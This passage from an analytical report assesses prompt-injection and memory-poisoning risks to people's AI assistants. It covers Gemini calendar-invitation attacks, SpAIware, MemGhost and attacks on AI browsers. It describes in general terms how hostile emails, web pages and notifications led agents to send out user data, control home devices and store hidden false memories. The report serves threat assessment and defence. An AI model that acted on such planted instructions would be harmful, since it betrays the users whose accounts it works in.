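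Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article does not identify the victims or the attackers. But the case shows that someone has put prompt injection into real phishing emails, which no scan of public web pages could have revealed.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

The clearest admission so far came from Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of rented computing. At the start of December 2026, a developer using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool reported on the Chinese forum V2EX that some replies to routine requests contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the user's email address as recorded in their coding software, and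 the agent's current task and operating instructions.

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would no longer return such measures as prompts. This does not fully explain what happened, because the developer received the same text in reply to a single request that carried the tool's identifier. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

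The developer sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. The company was apparently trying to identify abusive customers, and it seems to have selected them by their behaviour rather than by who they were. But the information it asked for would help identify someone trying to stay anonymous. The text came over a secure connection from the company's real servers, so even a user who deals only with reputable services would have received it.

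### Stolen conversations

There is much better evidence that malicious software copies people's AI conversations than that prompt injection succeeds, and it involves far more people.

In January 2026, news spread of two Chrome extensions that stole conversations with ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. *900K Users Compromised*, by the software security company OX Security, gives over 600,000 users for one and over 300,000 for the other. The extensions copied a legitimate product that adds an AI sidebar to web pages, so they worked as advertised. They asked permission to collect "anonymous" usage data, then sent complete conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to their operators every 30 minutes. One carried the "Featured" badge that Google gives to extensions that follow its recommended practices. OX Security alerted Google on 29 December 2025. Google replied the next day that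 it was reviewing the matter, and both extensions were still available when OX Security published its findings.

Microsoft later found activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 organisations' accounts, and found that updates switched data collection back on for users who had declined it. In some cases, browsers with built-in AI agents had downloaded the extensions without their users' explicit approval. Microsoft thought this happened because the names and descriptions were convincing, which suggests that agents can be fooled as easily as their users when choosing software.

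The figure of 900,000 counts installations, not people whose chats were stolen. Removing one extension opened the page for installing the other, so some people probably had both. Others may never have used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser. The number of victims was still probably very large. OX Security could not identify the operators.

Criminals also use password-stealing malware to steal data from AI tools. This malware traditionally collects saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Rubín, who leads threat research at the antivirus company Gen Digital, reports in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that several types now also take files belonging to AI agents, including conversation histories and the access tokens that keep a user logged in. Over three months, Gen Digital detected two of these types, Amatera and Remus, on the computers of tens of thousands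 of its customers.

Those figures may overlap, and they count detections rather than successful infections. The malware mainly targets coding agents such as Cursor, which programmers install on their own machines, so most journalists and activists have little of what it currently collects. That could change quickly because, according to Rubín, the operators of many such programs can add another product with a simple update, and the malware already on victims' computers will start collecting that product's files.

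Neither kind of theft targets particular people. But stolen conversations can be searched for a name, and OX Security listed sale on underground forums as one possible use. An intelligence agency interested in one reporter might therefore be able to buy conversations that criminals had already stolen from that reporter. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### Why a chat history is revealing

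Search engine records show what somebody wanted to know, and a conversation with an AI assistant often also shows why, because people get better answers when they explain their circumstances. They paste in documents, ask follow-up questions, and describe problems they have not yet discussed with anyone else.

Rubín makes a similar point about programmers. Their chat histories can contain unpublished source code, known weaknesses in a company's systems and the names of people on a project, which an attacker might otherwise spend days collecting. The account details stored with them include an email address, an organisation and a list of recent files. With this information and a stolen login, a thief could work out how to get into an account and whether it is worth the effort.

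Stolen chats may be more dangerous for people at risk. A journalist who asks an assistant to tidy up interview notes may expose a source who never agreed to have their words shared with a chatbot. A lawyer's draft can reveal the weak points of a client's case. A survivor of partner abuse who asks for help planning a move discloses where and when she intends to go. The browser extensions would have collected all of this, plus the addresses of the web pages each person had open.

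Check Point classed about 4% of the prompts it saw from organisations as high-risk for exposing sensitive data, up from 2% a year earlier. In business services the figure was 5.91%. At the average rate, an employee who sends 100 prompts a month would send about four high-risk prompts. This is a rough measure, because Check Point defined the categories itself and sells tools to prevent such leaks. But the rate would have to be many times lower for the theft of a long chat history to be harmless.

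### State-linked attackers

A limited search on 6 December 2026, with one news query and one web query, found no public case of a government or government-linked group using prompt injection against a named person's AI assistant. The search did not cover Google's September threat report or the archives of Amnesty International and Access Now, which helps activists with digital security, so a public case may still exist.

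The closest match came to light in early September. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, hid a request for help with a nuclear weapon inside malicious software that it used against a target in Ukraine. ESET, the Slovak security company that found the software, concluded that the group wanted the request to trigger the safety rules of any AI tool examining it, so that the tool would refuse to analyse the rest. Criminals had used a similar trick in June. The group was trying to hide from its victim's defenders, not to control the victim's own AI. The article does not name the target, but UAC-0099 is known for attacking the transport and energy sectors.

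State-linked groups do go after individuals. On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that a China-aligned group had impersonated a former White House official and an employee of the AI company Anthropic to steal the logins of AI policy experts. These victims probably use AI assistants more than most people do, yet the attackers wrote to them under false names, much as the attacker who deceived Keir Giles had done.

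Hackers also manipulate AI models that they are using themselves, and news reports sometimes call this prompt injection too. In a May 2026 threat report, Google described a group it tracks as UNC2814 that told a model to act as a security expert so that it would help look for flaws in internet routers. No one else's assistant was involved.

There are public cases of state-linked hackers using prompt injection, and many more of such hackers attacking particular people, but the search found none in which they used prompt injection to attack a particular person.

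### What the scans miss

Google's scan covered only public web pages, so it could not have found the email that Barracuda analysed or an invitation sent to one person's calendar. Companies that filter email can see such messages, but only those sent to their customers, and a freelance journalist or a small campaign group is less likely than a bank to be a customer.

A message written for a single reader is also hard to recognise. Google began by looking for wording common in known attacks, and it acknowledged that this could miss unusual ones. Investigators have many chances to find a text that criminals send to thousands of people, but someone who wants one dissident's calendar can write a new message each time and make it fit the dissident's ordinary correspondence, as a careful phishing email does. Google's archive also comes from the English-speaking web, so the scan is weak evidence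 about pages in Serbian or Arabic.

Sometimes the text appears only under particular conditions. Alibaba Cloud's servers sent theirs only when a request carried the exact identifier of the company's tool, and returned ordinary error messages if the identifier was slightly different, so Common Crawl would never have collected it. The practice became public because the developer's own computer received the reply and he examined it.

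A person whose agent runs on somebody else's servers has no such opportunity. Proofpoint found that one of the invitations offered to criminals included a command for the agent to delete the instructions once it had finished, so the victim's calendar might look normal afterwards. Only the provider's records would then remain, and the provider would have to know what to look for and be willing to publish what it found.

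## The 2025 calendar-invitation experiments on Google's Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the most detailed public study of attacks on one chosen user's assistant. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, sent hostile calendar invitations, emails and shared files to accounts that used Gemini. They presented their results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, after Google had changed its products in response.

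### How the experiments worked

The researchers attacked only their own accounts. They tested the Gemini website, the Gemini phone app, and a Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, Google's older voice assistant. The underlying models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, both long superseded.

Each attack was an indirect prompt injection, placed in text such as a meeting title. Nothing happened until the user asked a routine question, such as what was on the calendar that week. The assistant then read the hostile title along with the others and treated it as a request from the user. In many of the attacks, the assistant took the harmful action after the user's next ordinary reply.

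Google had tried to prevent one part of the system from hijacking another. In Gemini, a central model plans the work and divides it among specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the central model could start an agent, and each agent's working notes were private. But the agents had to send their answers back to the central model, and those answers included the hostile text.

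### What the assistants did

The researchers sorted their 14 scenarios into five classes. In short-term poisoning, the hostile text affects a single conversation. One assistant read offensive language aloud, and another recommended an investment that the attacker had chosen. The same method could present a link to a fake login page. The second class, long-term memory poisoning, can spread disinformation in later conversations.

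In the third class, tool misuse, the agent that reads the hostile text does the harm with another of its own tools. Gemini deleted an event from the victim's calendar in one test and added false ones in another. In the fourth class, text from the calendar triggered a different agent that controls the home. Gemini turned on the lights and a boiler and opened the windows. The last class works only on Android phones and involves other apps on the device. Gemini opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, started a file download, and joined a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker. It also sent out details of the user's meetings and email.

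Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the home experiment in a new apartment in Tel Aviv, where the lights went out, the boiler came on and shutters rolled up over four windows. The researchers believe this was the first time that hacking a generative AI system had physical consequences. Wired's description suggests that the "opened windows" may have been raised shutters. Raised shutters would be less useful to a burglar than open windows, but either would help someone outside with a camera.

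The paper presents all 14 scenarios as demonstrations, but its text describes the researchers running only eleven. They argued that phishing would work because the investment recommendation had worked. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The last scenario, a worm that would spread from one victim's contacts to the next, extended the email theft, and they did not release it.

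Some of the thefts were also smaller than their labels suggest. The stolen meeting data consisted of six titles, and the stolen email data was one subject line. A subject line can be very damaging if it names a source, but it reveals far less than a whole mailbox would. The paper gives no success rates. The videos show that each filmed attack worked at least once, but not how many attempts it took.

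### How the authors scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for car cybersecurity. They rated how much harm each scenario would do and how likely it was, then looked up the combination in a table.

The researchers rated each attack on four kinds of harm, from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four ratings as the overall one. A financial loss is critical above $10,000. An operational harm is minor if the user can easily undo it, like a deleted meeting, and critical if the user loses a whole account. For safety, switching on a boiler is moderate, opening a window is severe, and anything life-threatening is critical. For privacy, revealing someone's neighbourhood or town is moderate, and exposing their emails or filming them live is critical. Opening a window is therefore critical overall, because somebody could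 photograph the user at home.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | What scores 3 | What scores 0 | Most scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | Tools owned by threat actors, such as Pegasus | 3 |
| Expertise | A minor understanding of computers | A group of data scientists | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 |
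| Knowledge | Public information or none | How the assistant is built | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | Several months | 3 |
| User interaction | None | Heavy involvement by the user | 2 |

Someone with a computing degree could carry out most of the attacks with a laptop, at any time, after less than a day's preparation. They would need the victim's email address, and the victim would have to do something routine, such as asking about upcoming meetings. The scores for these six factors add up to 15, an average of 2.5, and the paper's threshold for "very likely" is 2.4. Phishing scores 0 on the last factor because the victim must also type in their details, so its average is about 2.2, which is "likely".

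The table below shows the authors' ratings, including their reassessment of the risk with better defences.

| Scenario | Worst harm | Likelihood | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming, opened windows, stolen emails, worm | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Likely | Very high | Medium |
| Stolen meeting details | Severe | Very likely | Very high | Medium |
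| Offensive speech, boiler, lights, location | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, file download | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Very likely | Low | Very low |

The authors reported that 73% of the threats posed a High to Critical risk, but only ten of the 14 threats they list, or 71%, are in that range. They may have counted video streaming twice because they delivered it both by invitation and by email, which would make the count 11 of 15, or 73%.

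The difference hardly matters, because the 73% is a share of a list that the researchers wrote themselves, not the probability that anything would happen to a Gemini user. If they had added five more kinds of spam, the figure would have dropped to about half without making any user safer.

The risk classes are fairly stable, since the same ten scenarios would still rate High or above if the average dropped from 2.5 to 1.8. Disagreeing by a point or two about, say, how much expertise the attacks need wouldn't justify dismissing the result. But what the six factors measure is a larger problem.

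### Easy is not the same as likely

All six factors measure how easy an attack is to carry out, and none measures whether anyone wants to carry it out. The car standard's term for its rating is more precise. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), the standard uses time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment to rate "attack feasibility". Nassi and colleagues added user interaction and called the result "likelihood".

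The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, assesses adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting. The six factors measure how much capability an attacker needs, but not whether an attacker with that capability exists, has a motive, or has picked this victim. "Very likely" in the paper therefore means something closer to "very easy for anyone who wanted to do it".

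Pegasus is a good test of the scale, since the paper names it as an example of equipment that scores 0. From the spyware developer's point of view, an attack like the one on the Serbian student would get 0 for equipment, expertise and preparation time. The attack can happen at any time (3), needs a private contact detail (2) and requires nothing from the victim (3), so the average is about 1.3, or "moderately likely". A government that buys the finished product needs far less skill and time, which might raise the average to about 2.2, or "likely". Both scores are lower than that of a hostile calendar invitation. Yet investigators have confirmed victims of Pegasus in several countries, and there is no known victim of the invitation attack.

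The equipment score is a reasonable estimate of how many people could mount an attack, because very few people have Pegasus. But a dissident needs to know what one particular government will do, and that government may already have bought Pegasus. For the dissident, the estimate should be higher if the attacker owns expensive spyware, but the scale lowers it.

The difference between the developer's score and the buyer's score points to another weakness. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) notes that the rules for certifying smart cards rate the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which the car standard does not do. It also cites researchers on self-driving cars who concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. The invitation study mostly scores the effort of repeating an attack. Less than a day is a fair estimate for somebody copying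 an attack that works, but the study's authors were specialists and took one technique from Rehberger's earlier work. Rehberger told Wired that the attacks might take a hacker some effort, while Cohen stressed that the researchers had written everything in plain English.

Averaging can also hide an obstacle that would stop most attackers. An attack that required secret knowledge of how Google built its assistant would score 0 for knowledge. With the other five scores unchanged, the average would be about 2.2, and the attack would still rate as "likely".

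### Whom the study had in mind

The adversaries in the paper are mostly people in the victim's own life. They include a spouse or boss who wants to know where the victim is, a burglar who wants the windows open, a colleague or private detective who wants the victim's data, and an obsessive fan who wants to film a celebrity. The paper also includes marketers and campaigners who send spam and propaganda. It does not discuss governments.

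The results are most persuasive for attackers like these, who cannot buy mercenary spyware but have the victim's email address and may know which assistant the victim uses and which devices are in the home. But a spouse who set up the smart home may still be able to control it directly, without deceiving an assistant, and a burglar needs a victim with internet-connected windows. The physical attacks apply to far fewer users than the email ones, and none of the six scores accounts for how many people have such windows.

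The study's typical user is a private individual who reads emails, schedules meetings and controls home appliances, so its ratings probably understate the harm to people at risk. It rates finding someone's neighbourhood or town as moderate. For a woman hiding from a violent former partner, this could put her life in danger, which would be a critical safety harm under the study's definitions and would raise the risk from High to Critical. Similarly, six meeting titles may be of no interest to a stranger, but a reporter's calendar could reveal whom she is about to meet.

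A real attacker would also have to find out things the researchers already knew. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into stages, found no reconnaissance stage in the video-streaming experiment. The researchers knew that the victim had an Android phone, used Gemini and would soon ask it about the calendar. Someone targeting a particular activist might have to guess all of this, or learn it from people who know her.

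Google and the researchers disagree about whether a stranger's invitation would reach the victim's calendar. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings on who can add invitations. The researchers replied that they had carried out some of the attacks through email subjects or document titles. In their paper, they list three calendar settings, including one that admits invitations from everyone, and argue that most people probably keep the default. They also concede that an attacker who has already corresponded with the victim has a better chance. According to Google's help page *Invite people to your Calendar event*, guests who have not interacted with the sender may need to accept by email before an event appears in their calendar.

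This weakens the claim that an attacker needs only an email address, at least for invitations. It doesn't affect attacks sent by email, since anyone can send an email. The filter is also least useful to the people this study most concerns. A former partner or colleague will usually count as a known sender, and so may the hundreds of strangers a journalist has replied to while looking for stories.

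### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google through its bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers on 6 March. In June, it described its defences in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which thanks the three researchers by name. Several of these defences existed on paper or in part at the time of the experiments, but the researchers found them either ineffective or not yet in use.

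In a statement published with the paper, Google listed three main changes. Gemini now asked users to confirm more of its sensitive actions, blocked more suspicious web addresses, and had better filters for hostile instructions. Google had rerun the researchers' original attacks, along with many variations, to check that the changes worked. It called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them, but also said the work had helped it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

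Wen said that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google can see far more of Gemini's traffic than anyone else, so his statement is reasonably good evidence that nobody was using the method on a large scale in 2025. It is weaker evidence that nobody was attacking individuals with a single message written for them, because such attacks are harder to recognise.

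Nassi and colleagues then rescored the risk, assuming an assistant had a full set of defences. They reasoned that an attacker would now need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. This lowered the average score from 2.5 to about 1.17, or "unlikely", and every scenario was rated between Very Low and Medium.

This reassessment deserves much less confidence than the experiments because it involved no testing. It is based on scores for a combination of defences that the paper recommended, which overlaps with what Google announced but is not the same. The result is also very sensitive to the scores. The cut-off for "unlikely" is 1.2, and one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return six of the 14 scenarios to High.

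### What has happened since the fixes

Or Yair, one of the three authors, soon tested the fixes. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026, describes how he attacked Gemini's voice assistant on Android through message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Slack. Gemini refused every time he tried the old method of controlling the home, so Google's fix had worked against the original attack. He then found a way round it and achieved "almost all" of the outcomes that the earlier fixes had supposedly ended. Gemini again controlled windows, lights and a boiler, revealed the user's location and streamed video through Zoom. His examples do not include stealing emails or deleting events, but they add forged messages from the victim's contacts and lasting changes to the assistant's memory and schedule.

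Yair reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google had sent the researchers its statement on the original fixes. On 14 November Google confirmed that an improved filter now stopped the attacks. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, reported that Google had made the fix on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. Jungco also reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory.

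The episode counts against the paper's reassessment. Yair's account mentions no cluster of processors or inside information, and he worked out by trial and error how the defence probably behaved. Even if we score him as an expert who needed months, the average on the paper's scale is about 1.8, which is "likely" rather than "unlikely". The rating for video streaming would then return to Very High. Yair knew Gemini's weaknesses unusually well, so most attackers would have found it harder, but a government could hire somebody like him.

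The move from invitations to notifications is an example of what NIST calls threat shifting, in which an adversary responds to a safeguard by changing the method, target or timing. It also changed who could reach the victim, because an attacker no longer depended on the calendar's settings and only had to make a message appear on the victim's phone. People who publish a phone number so that sources can reach them cannot easily prevent such messages.

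SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (January 2026) described another calendar attack, found by the security company Miggo Security. Its researchers used an invitation to make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in some companies' set-ups. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. This attack would suit a spy better than the boiler attack, because the victim might notice nothing unusual.

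Each published attack on Gemini has led to a fix, and on at least two occasions researchers then found another way to attack it. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google now collects newly discovered attacks, generates variations of them and retrains its filters on the results. That should make published attacks hard to reuse, but it will probably help less against a new one, which a well-funded attacker with a single target would try to develop.

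Newer models can still be misled, though the evidence varies with the task. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), researchers planted misleading content in Android apps and let AI models operate the phone. The content misled Gemini 3 Pro in 66.9% of the scored runs and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, in 57.9%. Adding a safety instruction lowered the figure for Flash to 41.5%. But *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested the newer Gemini 4 as a reviewer of security alerts, and planted text never got it to close a case. In some tests it treated the planted text as a sign of an attack. The sample was small, and the study describes such simple, fixed text as a weak test.

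Neither study attacked Google's own assistant with all its filters and confirmation requests in place. Google runs tests of that kind, comparing its products with and without each new defence, and Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often. But the company has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often a hostile message would work against a Gemini user today.

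## Later experiments on personal agents and their memory

Most of the attacks on Gemini affected a single conversation. Someone who wants to watch or mislead a particular person for months needs a lasting effect, which an assistant's memory can provide. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher whose work the Gemini team had drawn on, demonstrated this with ChatGPT in 2024.

### Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory

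OpenAI had recently added a memory feature to ChatGPT. Rehberger made a web page containing instructions for ChatGPT. If a user of the Mac app asked ChatGPT to read the page just once, it saved those instructions as a memory. After that, it sent everything the user typed and every reply to Rehberger's server, in that chat and in each new one.

According to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the attack combined two weaknesses. The first let data leak out of ChatGPT. Rehberger reported it in April 2023, and that December OpenAI fixed it in the web version only. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps were released with the same weakness. The second let a web page plant memories in ChatGPT. Rehberger reported it in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a matter of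 model safety rather than security. In June he sent a video of the two working together. OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September 2024, about 17 months after his first report.

It did not stop attackers from planting memories. Rehberger wrote that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories, and later work suggests this remained true for some time. In October 2025 the security company LayerX described another way to corrupt ChatGPT's memory lastingly, by tricking the user into submitting a malicious request (iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser*). *The Promptware Kill Chain* also lists ZombieAgent, a case from January 2026 in which an email or file left instructions in ChatGPT that persisted across chats.

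OpenAI's distinction between safety and security makes some sense when a planted memory only leads ChatGPT to recommend the wrong restaurant, which resembles any other bad answer. But in Rehberger's attack, the memory turned a leak of one conversation into a leak of all of them. A company that classifies the two parts of such an attack separately may underestimate both.

### Why memory matters for a chosen victim

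An attacker who plants a memory in an assistant needs to succeed only once. Otherwise, the attacker has to get hostile text in front of the assistant every time, and each attempt gives the provider's filters another chance to catch it and the victim another chance to notice something odd.

Memory also lets an attack cause harm months after the initial contact. A reporter's AI assistant might read a hostile email in January, save a note based on it, and affect what she does with a source in March, when neither she nor anyone helping her would have a reason to connect the two. Even if the provider learns to block that kind of email in February, the note may still be there.

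*The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes two kinds of persistence. A hostile email left in a mailbox affects the assistant only when the assistant retrieves it, for example because the user asks about something related. A planted memory enters every conversation, so it suits an attacker who cannot guess what the victim will ask.

ChatGPT users have some protection because they can read and delete their stored memories. Rehberger advised them to do so regularly, but few people are likely to. Personal agents' memories are harder to review, because the agents accumulate notes for weeks and some keep them in databases that weren't designed for people to read.

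Some companies already use a mild version of the method on visitors to their websites. Microsoft (2026) found sites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source.

### False memories from a single email

The most careful test of memory poisoning appeared in July 2026. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool called MemGhost that writes a single email to plant a chosen falsehood in a personal agent's memory. The attacker knows the victim's email address and that the victim uses an agent, but not which model runs it. The attacker gets one try and no feedback.

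The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no hint of this in its reply to the user, and acted differently in a later session because of that memory. They used a working mail server and inboxes that contained one hostile message among ordinary ones. The agents included OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The team wrote 108 cases on subjects including money, health and computer security, used 52 to develop the tool, and tested it on the other 56.

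They ran each test in two ways. In one, the user asked the agent to deal with the mail, then read the agent's reply. In the other, the agent checked the inbox by itself on a schedule, as many people set their agents to do.

| Model running the agent | Success with the user present | Success in the background |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 80.4% |
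| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 42.9% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.4% | 78.6% |

The background figures matter more for people at risk because the victim does nothing in that setting. The attack is zero-click, like the Pegasus infection of the Serbian student.

Simple attacks did much worse. Five kinds of hand-written email never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 in any of the 56 cases, but the plainest of them worked 78.6% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast. So the difficulty of the attack depends heavily on which model the victim uses. Against the better-defended models, a team that can build something like MemGhost has a much better chance than a casual attacker, and a government is more likely to have such a team.

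MiniMax scored low with the user present because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that users may find these attacks harder to spot as agents get better at working without showing their reasoning.

The paper gives too little attention to a test in which the researchers added a sentence to the user's request, asking the agent to say what it had checked and done. For GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's full success rate fell from 75% to 1.8% (one case in 56). For Sonnet 4.6, it fell by about half, to 23.2%. The abstract does not mention this test, but claims that MemGhost remains effective against several kinds of defence. The added sentence mostly exposed the attack rather than preventing it, since the GPT-5.4 agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. A user who read the reply would then have to delete the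 memory.

The percentages are better evidence than a single filmed attack, but they do not measure the risk to a real person. The researchers invented the users and the falsehoods, set up the agents themselves, and used AI models to judge the outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Memory attacks do not always spread or survive. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that hostile text could pass from one agent to the next through the files in which agents keep notes for later sessions. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, a page that collects the site's reports on the subject, adding a one-paragraph warning to an agent's standing instructions cut the spread to near zero for every text they tried. The researchers also searched archived posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts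 to spread text this way, none of them successful.

### Assistants that read mail, files and web pages

Other teams tried to extract data from an assistant, or to make it act, without necessarily storing anything in its memory. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent connected to a person's WhatsApp account could pass the message history to an attacker if the user had also connected a tool that the attacker controlled. *The Promptware Kill Chain* lists a similar theft from the same month, in which a malicious tool took an agent's conversations.

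That August, Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security for AI agents, revealed an attack on ChatGPT accounts connected to Google Drive. Its co-founder Michael Bargury told the Black Hat conference that a hijacked ChatGPT could search for private files, give false advice and suggest that the user install malicious software (TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT* (2025)). Lawyers, researchers and others who work with documents have an obvious reason to connect the two.

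By July 2026 such reports were arriving every few days. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within about ten days. One was Manifold Security, which examined Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude work in a person's logged-in accounts. Manifold found that another extension with access to Claude's website could start tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc. The user had to approve the task unless they had switched on the "Act without asking" setting. Anthropic had restricted a related flaw in May, but Manifold said a gap was still open in the version current in mid-July.

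The victim must already have a malicious extension installed. People install them readily, as the extensions that stole ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations show. But an attacker targeting one person would still have to get an extension onto that person's browser, and mass theft helps with that only if the attacker can buy access from the thieves.

A paper from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft, also from July, described attacks that give an agent false facts without changing its task. In one example reported by The Hacker News, a user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews and the agent clicks "Buy Now" instead. These attacks support the earlier warning that separating instructions from data would not be enough. The false facts make the agent's action appear to be what the user wanted, so a filter that looks for hostile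 commands may find none.

At the end of the month, Håkon Måløy published a finding that a document with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot in Word change the figures in a report it was helping to write, then copy the same instructions into the finished file. The user had to be drafting or editing with Copilot, and the hostile document had to be among the materials. Måløy had reported this to Microsoft 144 days earlier. Microsoft confirmed it and made two changes, but he could still reproduce the behaviour with altered wording on the day he published. For a campaign group that passes drafts between members, a falsified figure could do as much damage as a stolen file and might take longer to notice.

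Zenity returned to Black Hat in August 2026 with results on five AI browsers and browser assistants: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge (CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*). SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two of them in detail.

With Atlas, the user asked for something routine, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. In one demonstration, the browser read the victim's WhatsApp contacts and sent them all phishing messages. In another, it placed an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker, although a restriction should have stopped it from completing purchases. With Claude, the user asked for a summary of recent emails. The attacker obtained the contents of the inbox and access to every file in the victim's Google Drive, and could also take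 over Slack and X accounts.

Zenity reported the Atlas findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and the Claude findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report. Anthropic classified the reports it received as "informative", which usually means a company does not plan a specific fix. Neither company had patched the problems when SecurityWeek wrote about them. At least for Atlas, this is because the attack uses the product's main feature, which is to read web pages and act in the user's accounts.

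Zenity uses "zero-click" to mean that the victim clicks on nothing suspicious, but the victim must still ask the assistant to do something that exposes it to the hostile text. Pegasus requires no action from the victim. The difference is small for someone who has their mail summarised every morning, but large for someone who uses an AI browser twice a month.

Two more reports followed within days. Varonis, another security company, found that one click on a prepared link could make Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot, send out data from the apps connected to it. Varonis had told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

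Adversa AI described an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. After a user asked Grok to summarise a web page, it sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and the prompts from that conversation to an outside server, with no visible warning. Adversa reported this to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August, according to its *Grok chat history leak* (2026). The company's headline refers to "chat histories", which suggests a person's whole archive, but The Hacker News lists prompts only from the conversation in progress, which can still be enough to identify a source.

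Adversa, unusually, gave a success rate, though it told this to a reporter and left it out of its own account. It had tried the attack 20 times since June and succeeded eight times (40%). Even if those attempts were a fair sample, with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%. Even the low end would be high enough to worry a particular target. At 40%, an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, because whatever stopped the first would probably tend to stop the next. The victim would also have to ask Grok about a hostile page each time.

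### Meta Muse

Two weeks after Muse's release, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw in the assistant. Meta had been told about it but had neither commented nor issued a patch. The flaw was of limited use to most attackers because they could hijack Muse only if they already had malicious software on the victim's Mac. Such attackers can read a great deal without Muse, but hijacking it would also give them access to accounts and files that are not on the Mac.

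On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec reported a more serious result, which The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) described the next day. When Muse opened a hostile web page, an attacker could both alter the user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server. Muse did not ask the user for approval.

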